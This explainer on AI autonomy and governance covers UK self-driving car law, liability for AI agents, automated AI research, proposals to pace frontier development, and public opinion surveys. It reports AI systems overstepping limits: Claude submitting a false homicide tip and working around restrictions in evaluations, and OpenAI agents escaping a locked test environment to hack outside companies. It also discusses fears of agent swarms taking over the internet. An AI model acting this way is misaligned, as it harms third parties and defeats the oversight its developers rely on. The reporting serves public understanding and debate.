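Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a car may count as self-driving only if an authorised company takes responsibility for how it drives. The person in the driving seat becomes a "user-in-charge", who cannot be prosecuted for the way the car drives itself, so the company is responsible if the car speeds. The user still has to insure the car, stay fit to drive and take over when it gives proper warning. For journeys with nobody in charge on board, a licensed operator has further duties.

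Compensation is handled separately, under a 2018 act that requires the car's insurer to pay people injured in a crash that a self-driving car causes. The insurer can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer. A victim does not have to show which line of code failed. Such compulsory insurance rewards safety if insurers can tell which cars are safer and charge less for them. Any harm the policy does not cover goes uncompensated.

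The 2024 act also requires companies to name a person responsible for the safety information they give the regulator, which is similar to what the previous section proposed. Withholding such information or giving false information can be a crime. Most of this is not yet in operation. The government said in 2025 that it would implement the whole act in the second half of 2027, and in June 2026 it was still consulting on the safety principles.

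Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief written with the Ada Lovelace Institute, draws lessons from the act for AI agents. In the wedding case, its approach would let a company sell an agent for unattended spending only after a regulator had authorised it. The company would be legally responsible for what the agent bought, and an insurer would pay the man and the caterer before disputing liability with anyone else.

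The comparison has limits. Cars have number plates, and driving is one task that an examiner can watch, whereas a general agent may do tasks as different as booking a venue and editing a tax return. Insurers also have decades of claims data for cars but not for agents, and Tufts Now's *As AI use gives rise to major legal claims* (2026) reports that some have excluded certain AI incidents from their policies. A scheme limited to payments above a fixed amount would be easier to start with than one for agents in general.

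### Rights that are hard to use

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, asked the law firm AWO to test English law against four invented cases involving AI assistants. The first assistant offers emotional support but misses signs that a user's mental health is getting worse. The second manages a user's purchases and investments against her interests. The third gives wrong advice to people claiming housing or benefits, and the fourth gradually pushes a user towards intolerant political views. Wiggin's *Advanced AI Assistants* reports that the analysis, published in December 2025, found "insufficient protection" against the harms these assistants are likely to cause.

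*UK Laws Do Not Provide Effective Protection From Chatbot Harms* (Smakman, 2025) gives the institute's reasons. Some protections depend on how a product is defined. An assistant sold for "wellbeing" probably escapes the rules for medical devices, which apply only if the maker intends a medical purpose. Data protection law entitles users to general information about how a company processes their data, but not to an account of what the assistant did in their case. Nobody has settled what standard of care a developer must meet, so a user who receives invented legal advice may be unable to show that the developer was careless. People who have come to trust an assistant may also never notice that it has harmed them.

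The taskforce looked at the same law seven months later and thought it flexible enough. The two conclusions conflict less than they seem to, because the taskforce asked whether a judge could apply existing principles to an AI case, while the institute asked whether an ordinary person could bring such a case and win. The man could have a sound claim and still drop it, because he would need the agent's records and an expert to interpret them, and the legal costs might exceed £18,000.

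The institute's political example is less convincing evidence of a legal gap than the benefits example. English law does not compensate people whose friends or newspapers talk them into intolerant opinions, and there are good reasons to keep courts out of that question. In the benefits example, the user can lose income she was entitled to and has little money to sue with.

### A false tip in Philadelphia

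Liability law offers little remedy when a machine does wrong but causes no loss that a court can measure. On 18 July 2026 Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page belonged to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. Claude filled in the page's form as though it might have information about a killing, and submitted it.

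Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police knew nothing about the false tip until Anthropic told them. They then found it in the website's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that nobody had forwarded it to them. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) dates the notice to 7 October, 81 days after the tip. The police called it unacceptable that detecting and reporting the tip took more than two months. They also pointed out that unsolved cases involve "real victims, grieving families".

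In Pennsylvania, a person who pretends to give police information about a crime, knowing that he has none, commits an offence. A prosecutor would struggle to apply that law to Claude's tip, since Claude is not a person and no employee is known to have intended the tip. The police could hardly sue for damages either, because the spam filter caught the tip before it caused them any real loss. A tip that named an innocent man and reached a detective would have been much more serious, although the model's behaviour might have been almost the same.

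On 9 October Anthropic published a report explaining this case and others, including one in which a model should have stopped before submitting forms on a government website but did not. Anthropic said that most of the behaviour was a kind of "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction when it cannot finish a task. The company notified the agencies involved, briefed the White House, said it was changing its training and suspended live internet access in its internal evaluations. This kind of accountability is useful, and a company that expected a lawsuit over every such report might have published less. But Anthropic decided what to examine, how to describe it and when to tell the police about the tip.

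### Who pays, who reports and who inspects

The most obvious question for the public to settle is who bears the loss when an agent's mistake costs money, since English law and the new European directive often leave it with the user. Courts have traditionally been wary of claims for purely financial loss because one careless act can cost thousands of strangers money, with no clear limit. This is less of a worry when an agent uses a payment card, because the card has a limit and the company can set a lower one. Making companies that sell agents refund mistaken purchases up to, say, £20,000 would raise the price for everyone, including people who check every payment. Voters should know about this trade-off, and could reasonably choose cheaper agents with more risk.

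Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick, the Carrot and the Net* (2025) compares liability with two alternatives. A government could give companies immunity from lawsuits if they accept outside audits and publish more about their systems, or it could set up a fund that compensates victims regardless of who was at fault. New Zealand has run such a fund for accidental injuries since the 1970s, and in return people there give up most of their rights to sue. A fund would suit the caterer, who needs the money soon and may never find out which company made the error. If every company paid the same contribution, though, the careless ones would have little reason to improve. Immunity would encourage openness, but without a fund it would leave the caterer to bear the loss.

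A reporting rule needs a threshold and a deadline. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives large AI developers 15 days to report critical safety incidents to the state, but it defines those incidents mainly by deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, so the false tip would probably not have qualified. A lower threshold would bring in many trivial reports. A deadline that starts when the company discovers an incident does not speed up discovery, so preventing another 81-day wait would also mean requiring companies to check what their agents have been doing. The rule could require companies to tell the people affected as well as a regulator, because the caterer cannot ask for a correction to a review she does not know about.

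Inspection is harder to agree on, because records that help one person can reveal another's private information. The agent's log would show the caterer how the mistake happened, but it might also contain the man's bank balance and his messages to his fiancée. Once a lawsuit has begun, a judge can release just the relevant part. The British act on automated vehicles provides for inspectors who can investigate incidents without having to establish blame, much as air accident investigators do. Similar inspectors for agents could read the whole log in confidence and publish the cause, if Parliament gave them the power to demand logs and staff who could understand them.

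## How far should AI be left to develop AI?

Claude's false tip to the Philadelphia police came out of Anthropic's own work on its models. AI agents now do a growing share of that work, including much of what goes into building the next models. Researchers call it recursive self-improvement when an AI system builds a better system, which builds a better one in turn, with people doing little or nothing. The Decoder reports that Anthropic has described full recursive self-improvement, limited only by computing power, as one of three possible futures. The company said that in that future, rare faults in a model's behaviour could compound until people lost control.

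### Why this delegation is different

Most of the machines discussed so far affect a limited group of people. A driverless taxi endangers people on its streets, and a benefits system endangers its claimants. But a general-purpose model carries its faults into every product that companies build on it, and it can do damage before its release. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July that its agents had escaped a locked test environment, reached the internet and hacked at least two outside companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

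Automated research could also leave less time for every other decision about autonomy. Suppose a parliament needs two years to write a rule about AI agents, and companies release a much stronger model every six months. The rule arrives four generations late. If AI halves the time between models, the rule arrives eight generations late and is based on evidence about error rates or human oversight from models that few people still use.

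Outsiders also can't count what an AI company's agents do on its own computers, whereas San Francisco's fire department could count the times a driverless car got in its way. Anthropic admits, on the page where it proposes new measurements, that "the world can't see what's going on inside AI labs".

There is a good case for leaving AI companies alone. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If Amodei is right, slower research will mean more deaths, as keeping a safe driverless car off the road does. But Waymo had a record of 271 million miles when it asked for trust, and machines that design their successors have no comparable record.

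### How much of the work AI leads

Most of the public data on how much AI contributes to AI development comes from Anthropic. Claude wrote more than 80% of the company's code by June 2026 and over 90% in September, according to its securities filing. But writing code is only part of the work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides making a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) into engineering and research. An engineer who has AI write nearly all the code can still decide what to build.

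Anthropic therefore also estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The company had its own models rate the work, which weakens the estimate because AI was judging how much AI had done. In Anthropic's earlier study of agents, Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none, and the same mistake here would make the 26% too low. The trend is more believable than the level, because a steady bias in either direction could hardly produce such a large rise in six months.

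The share of the work Claude does is also different from the gain in speed. If the 26% is a share of working time, and Claude did that part instantly while everything else went at the old pace, the whole would go about 35% faster (1 divided by 0.74). In practice, Claude takes some time to do its part and also speeds up the rest. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic, in its August risk report, described its research as significantly faster with AI, but not yet twice as fast.

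METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, has checked some of this from inside Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

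Outsiders cannot easily judge who is right. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic, which had the right to remove any non-public information from the findings, removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the details could speed up other developers. This is sensible, but it will apply to almost any evidence that would help the public decide. METR added that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides were unsure what to make of it.

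### Who has claimed the decision

On 4 June 2026 Anthropic became the first leading AI company to call explicitly for a worldwide mechanism to pause development. On 28 July employees of several companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that they asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI down, should that become necessary. Willison (2026) counted 1,324 signatures a few days later, including that of OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The signatories' case for being heard is that they see the work up close. OpenAI endorsed the idea in a statement reproduced in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger thezvi. The company said it hoped to contribute to government-led work alongside other labs and the open-source community, but it did not list the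 general public among the participants.

Amodei went further on 12 September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build itself, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face had behaved like a fanatical collective. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers. His plan had three steps:

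- Companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, a step Anthropic committed to at once.
- Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law stands in the way.
- Democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

Amodei wrote that "society must have a say in how this technology is used" and that a slower pace would leave more time for public deliberation. So the public would discuss how to use AI, while companies and governments would set the pace.

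In November, Amodei (2026) turned the plan into an outline for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The outline covered risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing in general. He suggested that a company might wait 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build the next one. He still opposed a pause, because he thought it infeasible and feared that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first. Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman had welcomed the September essay within hours, but people outside Anthropic responded coolly to the November proposals, according to Terry (2026) in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*.

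Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want Congress to decide how far AI should be left to develop AI, along with much else about the technology. In September they introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The magazine Reason reported in November that Casar's priority for the next Congress was a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement. The public's usual role is to elect the people who vote on the bill, but others are trying to put pressure on politicians directly. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes the launch of Team Human, a public movement that demands an international agreement to slow AI down.

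President Trump's administration prefers to leave the decision mostly to the companies. On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord on what Trump calls "super intelligence". Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the accord is voluntary and provides for internal and external audits and scrutiny by company boards, and that the White House was considering whether to make it binding. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The vice president praised working with AI companies rather than regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). In November Trump said that he did not mind guardrails, but later that month he told foreign leaders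 that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", as Bloomberg reported. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg spoke at the White House of the need to build public confidence, which would reassure people without giving them a part in the decision.

David Sacks, who advises Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios, meaning that companies shape the rules that are supposed to control them. The suspicion is reasonable, because audits and embedded evaluators cost a small company more, relative to its income, than a large one, and a leader may gain when the law slows everyone down. But a compulsory wait between model generations would most constrain the company with the strongest models, which in September was arguably Anthropic.

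Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, raised a similar suspicion from the opposite side. He agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes the dangers worse, and he wants regulation, but he objected to letting the industry police itself. He pointed out that Amodei's company was winning the race it proposed to slow. Sacks and Karpf could both be right about Anthropic's interests and still disagree about everything else, since a self-interested proposal can be a good one. Their criticism shows why a rule the companies wrote might not persuade anyone outside them.

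### The stag hunt

Hélène Landemore, a political scientist at Yale University, and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first minister of digital affairs, propose that a global citizens' assembly set the pace of AI development. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore and Tang, 2026) describes the assembly as a large mini-public that would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of both the labs and national governments.

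Company leaders who say they want to slow down keep racing, because the labs compete with each other and the United States competes with China. Competition with China is the labs' best excuse for not slowing down, since "If we slow down, China wins" is the main American argument against binding rules.

Axios called the labs' position a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by racing whatever the others do. Landemore and Tang think it is closer to a stag hunt, named after a story by Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Hunters can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts, but any one of them can leave to catch a hare, a small but certain meal. They all prefer the stag, and a hunter settles for the hare only when he stops trusting the others to stay.

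Some invented numbers show how much trust this takes. The table gives the value of each choice to one lab.

| | All the others hold back | At least one other races |
|---|---|---|
| This lab holds back | 4 | 0 |
| This lab races | 3 | 3 |

Let p be the probability that all the other labs hold back. Restraint is then worth 4p on average and racing is worth 3, so restraint is the better choice only if p is above 3/4. With five labs, each has four rivals. If each rival independently holds back with probability q, all four do so with probability q⁴, which exceeds 3/4 only if q is above about 0.93. Even if every lab is 90% likely to hold back, the chance that all four rivals do so is only about 66%, so each lab races, although all five would prefer that everyone held back.

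Real labs watch each other rather than acting independently, and if one departs from what the others are doing, the rest may follow. The more closely their behavior matches, the closer the requirement for each lab falls to 75%. But it also means that one scandal could destroy trust in all of them at once.

A more serious difficulty is that the table's payoff of 3 for racing while everyone else waits depends on the chance of disaster. Suppose a lone lead would be worth 6 if all went well and nothing if it ended in disaster. At a 50% chance of disaster it is worth 3, as in the table. At 5% it is worth 5.7, which is more than the 4 from joint restraint. A lab that believed this would be in a prisoner's dilemma after all, and proof that its rivals were waiting would only encourage it to race. With these numbers, the game is a stag hunt only if each player puts the chance of disaster above one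 in three. If a disaster is much worse than losing the race, a smaller chance is enough. Landemore and Tang assume that a shared slowdown is worth more than a temporary lead that might ruin everyone, but some of the people they need to persuade do not believe the danger is that large.

### Could an assembly supply the assurance?

Landemore and Tang argue that the hunters need a way to verify that everyone is at their post and a witness whom all sides believe. Embedded evaluators could do the verifying, but if the labs bring them in and define the risk thresholds they apply, they will not reassure a rival company, let alone a rival government. METR's experience supports this concern, since the company it was assessing decided which evidence the public could read.

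An assembly could solve part of the problem by setting the thresholds. Its members could decide, for example, what outsiders must be able to check before a company lets AI lead half of its research. This is a judgement about acceptable risk, which people with no stake in any lab could make more credibly than Anthropic or OpenAI. Polls would be a poor substitute because they give only broad indications of how people might judge different proposals, as Frazier (2026) notes when introducing an interview with Tang in *Citizens’ Assemblies in AI Governance*.

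Secrecy makes it much harder for the assembly to be the witness. Its members would need to see the evidence that Anthropic withheld or trust someone to read it for them. If hundreds of people from around the world saw it, some of it would probably leak and speed up the developers it was meant to slow. If only the evaluators saw it, the assembly could only repeat what they said. METR's researchers did see it and were still unsure how to interpret it.

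Time is also short. In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. If his September warning about a swarm was right, the danger could arrive between March and September 2027. Before an assembly could begin its discussion, organisers would have to recruit members on every continent, find interpreters and brief everyone. The assembly could hardly rule on each new model, but it could set conditions in advance, such as a level of automation at which companies must stop and wait, and leave the evaluators to report when a company reached it. This would work only if the assembly finished before the first company reached that level, and METR thinks one early warning threshold may already have been passed.

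Even a quick and well-informed assembly could not make anyone obey. A government can penalize racing. In the example, a penalty that cut the value of racing from 3 to 2 would lower the required confidence from 75% to 50%, and each of the five labs would need to be only about 84% reliable. An assembly can embarrass a company that ignores it. That may matter to a company whose staff signed the July statement, but it probably matters less to one that never wanted to slow down. A national assembly would have more force if a legislature had promised to vote on its recommendations, though only over companies in that country.

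Rival states are the hardest case. To represent humanity, the assembly would need members from China, but the Chinese government could stop them from taking part or speaking freely. Beijing would have little reason to trust the conclusions of an assembly without Chinese members, while Washington might suspect any who took part of following instructions. When the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1987 to destroy their medium-range missiles, each sent inspectors to the other's bases. Research programs running in data centres are harder to count than missiles, and neither Washington nor Beijing has let the other's inspectors into its AI companies. In September the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. The hotline may help each side learn of accidents, but neither can use it to check whether the other has slowed down.

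## What do people say when they are asked?

Nobody has convened the global assembly that Landemore and Tang propose, but researchers have asked many thousands of people how much they would leave to machines. Some ran quick polls, while others first gave people time to study and discuss the subject, which can change their answers.

### Polls about control

In 2025 the Pew Research Center found that half of American adults were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, and that a majority wanted more control over its use in their own lives. The poll did not establish what sort of control they wanted, which could range from a settings page to a law. People were more permissive about some uses. About seven in ten said AI should play at least a small part in searching benefit claims for fraud. That answer could cover a program that suggests files for an officer to check, or a system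 like Robodebt, Australia's automated welfare debt scheme.

*Americans on Regulating Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Program for Public Consultation, 2025) reports on a July 2025 survey by a research group at the University of Maryland. Large majorities of both Republicans and Democrats supported three proposed regulations for AI programs that make decisions with serious effects on people's lives, for example in healthcare or banking. The researchers introduced the subject by telling respondents that some AI programs had broken regulations without being told to, given out false information, made flawed decisions or treated some groups unfairly. All of this is true, and people need some information to judge a rule, but an introduction about cancers that radiologists found with AI would probably have produced less support for regulation.

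### Which everyday tasks would people hand over?

*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) asked 289 American adults about tasks such as booking a trip or suggesting what a set of symptoms might mean. There were 45 tasks in nine areas of life, and each person rated one randomly chosen task from each area. The main question was how much of the task they would want an AI system to do if it could do all of it, scored from 0 (none) to 4 (the entire task).

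| Area of life | Average score |
|---|---|
| Travel | 2.40 |
| Communication | 2.37 |
| Learning | 2.26 |
| Household | 2.09 |
| Personal finance | 2.07 |
| Work | 1.96 |
| Medicine and physical health | 1.95 |
| Creative work | 1.93 |
| Mental health and emotional support | 1.51 |

The averages are fairly close together for every area except mental health, but answers within the same area differ. In personal finance, 17% of answers were for AI to do the entire task and 19% were for it to do nothing. For mental health, 32% were for no AI at all and 10% were for AI to do everything. Across all nine areas, only 15% of answers were for AI to do the whole task.

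Trust was the best predictor of these answers. With other factors held constant, people who trusted the AI one point more on a five-point scale wanted about half a point more automation. People also wanted more if they expected to save money or had already used AI for the same task, and less if they worried that their lives would become less fulfilling. Worries about privacy made no measurable difference after controlling for the other factors. These are correlations, so people may trust AI with a task partly because they want it automated.

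Wheeler and colleagues conclude that people often prefer to keep final authority while AI does much of the work. One participant, for example, wanted an agent to find appointment times but to "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment". The evidence for this conclusion is limited. It comes from 2,156 written answers about how the AI should do the task. About 66% asked for help or collaboration and 48% asked the AI to carry out the task itself, with some asking for both. Only 8.8% explicitly kept the right to review, approve, choose or overrule. Others may have taken that right for granted, since the question did not mention it. People who wanted no AI for a task were not asked this question.

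Everyone in the sample had used AI before, more than half used a language model at least daily, and 62% had a positive view of AI. They would probably hand over more to AI than the average American would.

Yijia Shao and colleagues (2025) asked 1,500 American workers how much human involvement they wanted in 844 tasks across 104 occupations, and asked AI experts how much the same tasks technically needed. Workers most often wanted an equal partnership with AI. For nearly half of the tasks, they wanted more human involvement than the experts thought necessary.

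Both groups may be right. An expert could correctly judge that AI can write a safety report alone, while the engineer who has to sign it still wants to take part because she will answer for it, likes the work or fears for her job. The gap may also have grown, since AI has become much more capable in the more than a year since the experts gave their ratings.

### How a Deliberative Poll works

A survey may ask people about something they have never thought about before. The American political scientist James Fishkin devised Deliberative Polling in 1988 to find out what a representative group would think if it had time and good information. He now directs Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab, which runs many of these polls online. *Beyond Polarization* (2026), a study of how opinions change in such discussions, describes much of the procedure:

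1. Polling firms recruit a sample that resembles the population, and the organisers pay people for their time.
2. The participants fill in a questionnaire. Usually a control group, which will not take part in the discussions, fills in the same one.
3. The participants read a briefing with the arguments for and against each proposal. There are typically three to six items on the agenda.
4. They discuss the proposals by video in groups of about ten. Software runs the queue of speakers and gives each of them up to 45 seconds before the next person's turn.
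5. Each group drafts and ranks questions, and a panel of experts with competing views answers the most popular ones.
6. Everyone, including the control group, fills in the questionnaire again.

The participants do not have to agree on anything. The researchers subtract any change in the control group's answers from the change in the participants' answers. This removes the effect of events that both groups experienced between the two questionnaires, such as news of a driverless car crash.

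In *Knowledge and support for AI in the public sector*, Arnesen, Broderstad and colleagues (2024) asked people in Norway whether the state should be open to using AI to decide where to settle refugees, which people on sick leave to invite to a meeting about returning to work, and which prisoners to release on parole. They measured support from 1 to 7, with 4 as neutral. On parole, average support rose from 3.58 to 4.49 among the 118 people who deliberated and fell from 3.49 to 3.42 in the control group of 89, according to the paper's supplement. Subtracting the control group's change gives an estimated effect of about one point, a shift from mild opposition to mild support. The same calculation gives a rise of about 0.9 for refugees and 0.8 for sick leave.

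The participants had read a briefing, talked to each other and heard experts, and the study cannot separate the effects of the three. They also did not endorse a machine that decides alone, because "using AI" can mean a parole board reading a computer's risk score. The researchers drew 24,001 people at random, but fewer than 1% took part. About 61% of those who did had a higher education, compared with 37% of everyone drawn. Adjusting the results for age, sex and county barely changed the findings, but it did not correct for education or interest in the subject. The events took place in June and September 2022, before ChatGPT came out.

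### Deliberation about AI agents

In November 2025 the Stanford lab used the method to ask how AI agents should behave. The Industry-Wide Forum had 503 participants from the United States and India, and its partners were six companies that develop or use AI, including Meta and Microsoft. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were cautious about using them in medicine and finance. They were more open to these uses with safeguards for privacy or user control, such as requiring the agent to get approval before completing an action.

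Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* reports that participants consistently wanted to know when they were dealing with an agent. In both countries they preferred agents that adapt to the local culture, but wanted these agents to ask users about their customs rather than guess from their location or language.

Both summaries describe these findings in words, without percentages from before and after the discussions, so readers cannot tell whether deliberation made people more cautious about medicine and money or whether they were already cautious. The samples are also too small for fine comparisons. If half the participants came from each country, a percentage for either one has a margin of error of about six points. In October 2025 the lab held another poll, on Colorado's law about algorithms that make important decisions. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation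 on AI Policies* lists 202 participants from across the country and 52 from Colorado, so the margin for Colorado alone is about 14 points. Stanford has announced a second Industry-Wide Forum for 2026, with more companies.

An earlier forum, in October 2024, brought together about 900 people from India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey. *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*, a summary by CDDRL, the Stanford centre that houses the lab, reports that participants were less comfortable with agents completing tasks autonomously if they could not see what the agents were doing. It also reports that they preferred to choose whether an agent remembers their past behaviour instead of having the company set a default. Meta's *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI* reports that participants at the same event supported personalised AI with transparency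 and user controls, but does not mention their discomfort with autonomous action.

Participants became less wary in some respects as they learned more. After the 2024 discussions, fewer of them agreed that more proactive agents are intrusive. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Navigating the Future of AI* reports that views of AI also became more positive at a 2023 forum about chatbots, which had 1,545 participants from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Together with the Norwegian result, this suggests that quick polls may underestimate how much people would accept if they knew more. It could also mean that the briefings or the experts made AI look good, or that people who agree to spend hours discussing AI are easier to persuade.

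### The Global Dialogues

The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, runs regular international surveys called Global Dialogues, in which participants answer questions and read and vote on each other's reasons. The ninth round, in 2026, had 1,103 participants from 69 countries. Of these, 70.6% thought AI should never set a criminal sentence, even if it decided more accurately than people, and 65.8% thought the same about deciding the rules that everyone lives under.

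The question allowed for a more accurate machine, so respondents were in effect choosing between Weizenbaum's position and McCarthy's, and most sided with Weizenbaum. At least 45% of every demographic group agreed with one participant's explanation that humans should make the decisions because they are the ones affected. That reason applies to many decisions besides sentencing, including some that people seem happy to delegate, so it probably does not fully explain their view.

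In the sixth round, which was about agents, the Collective Intelligence Project reports that around eight in ten respondents preferred agents that ask permission before acting on things like money, medical care or family logistics, even if asking made the agents slower. Among people who used AI at work every day, 94% wanted a person to step in when it made a mistake. About three-quarters of respondents thought automatic refunds for an AI system's financial mistakes were very important, and most said the companies that build the systems should be mainly responsible. These answers suggest that many respondents would want the seller of the wedding agent to refund the £18,000.

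Answers depend on how the question is framed. In the survey's ninth round, 36.6% agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their elected representatives. But when asked how they would most like their community to make decisions, only 3.7% chose an AI that decides for them, and 8.4% chose a human who does. About half wanted to decide themselves, with an AI helping them understand the issues. The 36.6% may therefore reflect a low opinion of politicians more than a wish to be governed by machines.

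The project recruits participants through Prolific, a website where people take surveys for money. In the ninth round, 67% were under 35, and participants were disproportionately urban and comfortable with technology. The organisers say the survey is not a representative poll of any country, and its average of 16 people per country is too few for one.

The survey gives only a rough picture of regional differences. In the sixth round, people in Asia tended to trust AI companies more and government less, while Europeans did the opposite. National samples are better for comparing countries. When Pew surveyed 25 countries in 2025, about half of adults in the United States and Italy were more concerned than excited about AI, but only 16% in South Korea were. Members of a global assembly would bring these differences with them, and a limit that seems obvious to Italians may seem too cautious to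 Koreans.

### The Moral Machine

The most famous attempt to ask the public about autonomous machines is the Moral Machine, a website that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology launched in 2016. Each visitor saw 13 situations in which a driverless car could not avoid killing someone, and chose who should die. For example, the car might have to either hit two elderly pedestrians or crash into a barrier and kill the child inside. In 2018, Edmond Awad and colleagues reported almost 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. The strongest preferences were for saving humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The preference for the young was weaker in a group of countries that included Japan and Saudi Arabia.

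Visitors to the Moral Machine website had found it themselves, and many were young men, so even their 40 million decisions could not represent the world. A deeper problem was that they had to choose a victim. In 2020 the psychologists Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray let people say that a car should treat the two sides equally, and most preferred a car that gave human lives equal value. Some of the website visitors' apparent preference for saving the young may therefore have arisen because they could not refuse to choose. Germany's ethics commission had already said in 2017 that cars must not select victims by age or sex.

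Other critics object that the dilemmas have little to do with driving. A car whose brakes have failed can rarely predict with certainty who will die, let alone detect how old they are. Its makers must decide how fast it approaches a crossing and how much room it gives a cyclist, and these choices affect who bears the risk thousands of times a day. The experiment also assumed that the car would make the decision. Visitors could say whom it should kill, but not how safe it had to be before a company could put it on their street, or whether they wanted it there at all.

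### Wording and behaviour

The word "autonomous" itself affects people's answers. Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 2,702 participants for *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*. They described an AI as autonomous, as able to feel, as both or as neither. When they called it autonomous, people saw AI in general as more of a threat but did not change their minds about how to regulate it. The researchers defined autonomy as the capacity to govern oneself, which is close to the human sense of the word that Johnson and Verdicchio thought misled people about machines. People might find a system less threatening if it were described only as doing work that nobody checks before it takes effect, though for a benefits office that description might worry them more.

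The effect on policy is less certain than this one result suggests. Pauketat and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people who read about autonomous robots became more willing to halt robotics research. They also cite evidence that people trust automated decisions more when a question names a field, such as justice or public health, than when it refers to "AI" in general. A poll about AI as a whole may therefore overstate the public's hostility to most particular uses.

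What people say about agents can also differ from what they do with them. Eight in ten respondents in the Global Dialogues wanted agents to ask first, yet users of Claude Code approved nearly all of its requests, and many turned the requests off. The comparison is imperfect, because programmers can undo many mistakes and a patient often cannot. Both attitudes can also be sincere, since a person may want the right to refuse a payment and still tire of being asked repeatedly.

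Experiments with real choices help explain why approval matters so much to people. In 2015 Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues found that people who had watched an algorithm make mistakes were less willing to rely on it, even when it made better forecasts than they did. In a 2018 study, the same researchers found that many more people chose to use the algorithm when they could adjust its forecasts, even if only slightly.

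This fits the finding that participants in the Stanford forum were more open to risky uses if they could approve the final action. It also suggests that a company can win people's acceptance by giving them a little control, whether or not that control prevents any harm. Human reviewers often miss a machine's errors, so the public may be asking for a safeguard that reassures them more than it protects them. None of these surveys told respondents how often human reviewers catch mistakes, and people who knew might answer differently.

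### Where the answers agree and where they differ

In nearly all of this research, people's answers depend heavily on the task. They are most willing to delegate routine jobs such as travel bookings, and much less willing to delegate emotional support, medical care or criminal punishment. Most want a machine to do some things but not everything. Large majorities say they want to approve an agent's actions when a question includes that option, although few of Wheeler's participants brought it up themselves.

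The findings on money are less consistent. Participants in the Stanford forum were cautious about financial tasks, and in the sixth round of the Global Dialogues hardly anyone had let AI handle their finances. But Wheeler's participants gave personal finance a middling score, and more of them wanted full automation there than in medicine or at work. The category is probably too broad, since it includes both cancelling an unused subscription and investing a pension, where a mistake costs far more.

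The findings on criminal justice are harder to reconcile. Norwegians came to support some use of AI in parole decisions, while most respondents in the Global Dialogues ruled it out for sentencing. The Norwegians had discussed the subject with experts, they live in a country where people trust the state, and the question they answered left room for a human to decide. Any of these could explain the difference. To find out which, researchers would have to ask both questions in the same country, before and after deliberation.

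Much of this research also covers people's views on how much a machine should do for them. Far less of it covers what a machine that someone else controls may do to them, although pedestrians, benefit claimants and the caterer in the wedding example are all in that position. Someone's willingness to let an agent write her emails doesn't show whether she thinks a stranger's agent should be allowed to publish a review of her business without anyone reading it first.

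## How could a public debate be organised, and would it change anything?

A survey can show what people think about machine autonomy, but nobody has to act on the answers. A public debate can do more if it reaches someone who can change a law, a contract or a product. How the debate is organised affects whether it reaches them.

### Five forms of debate

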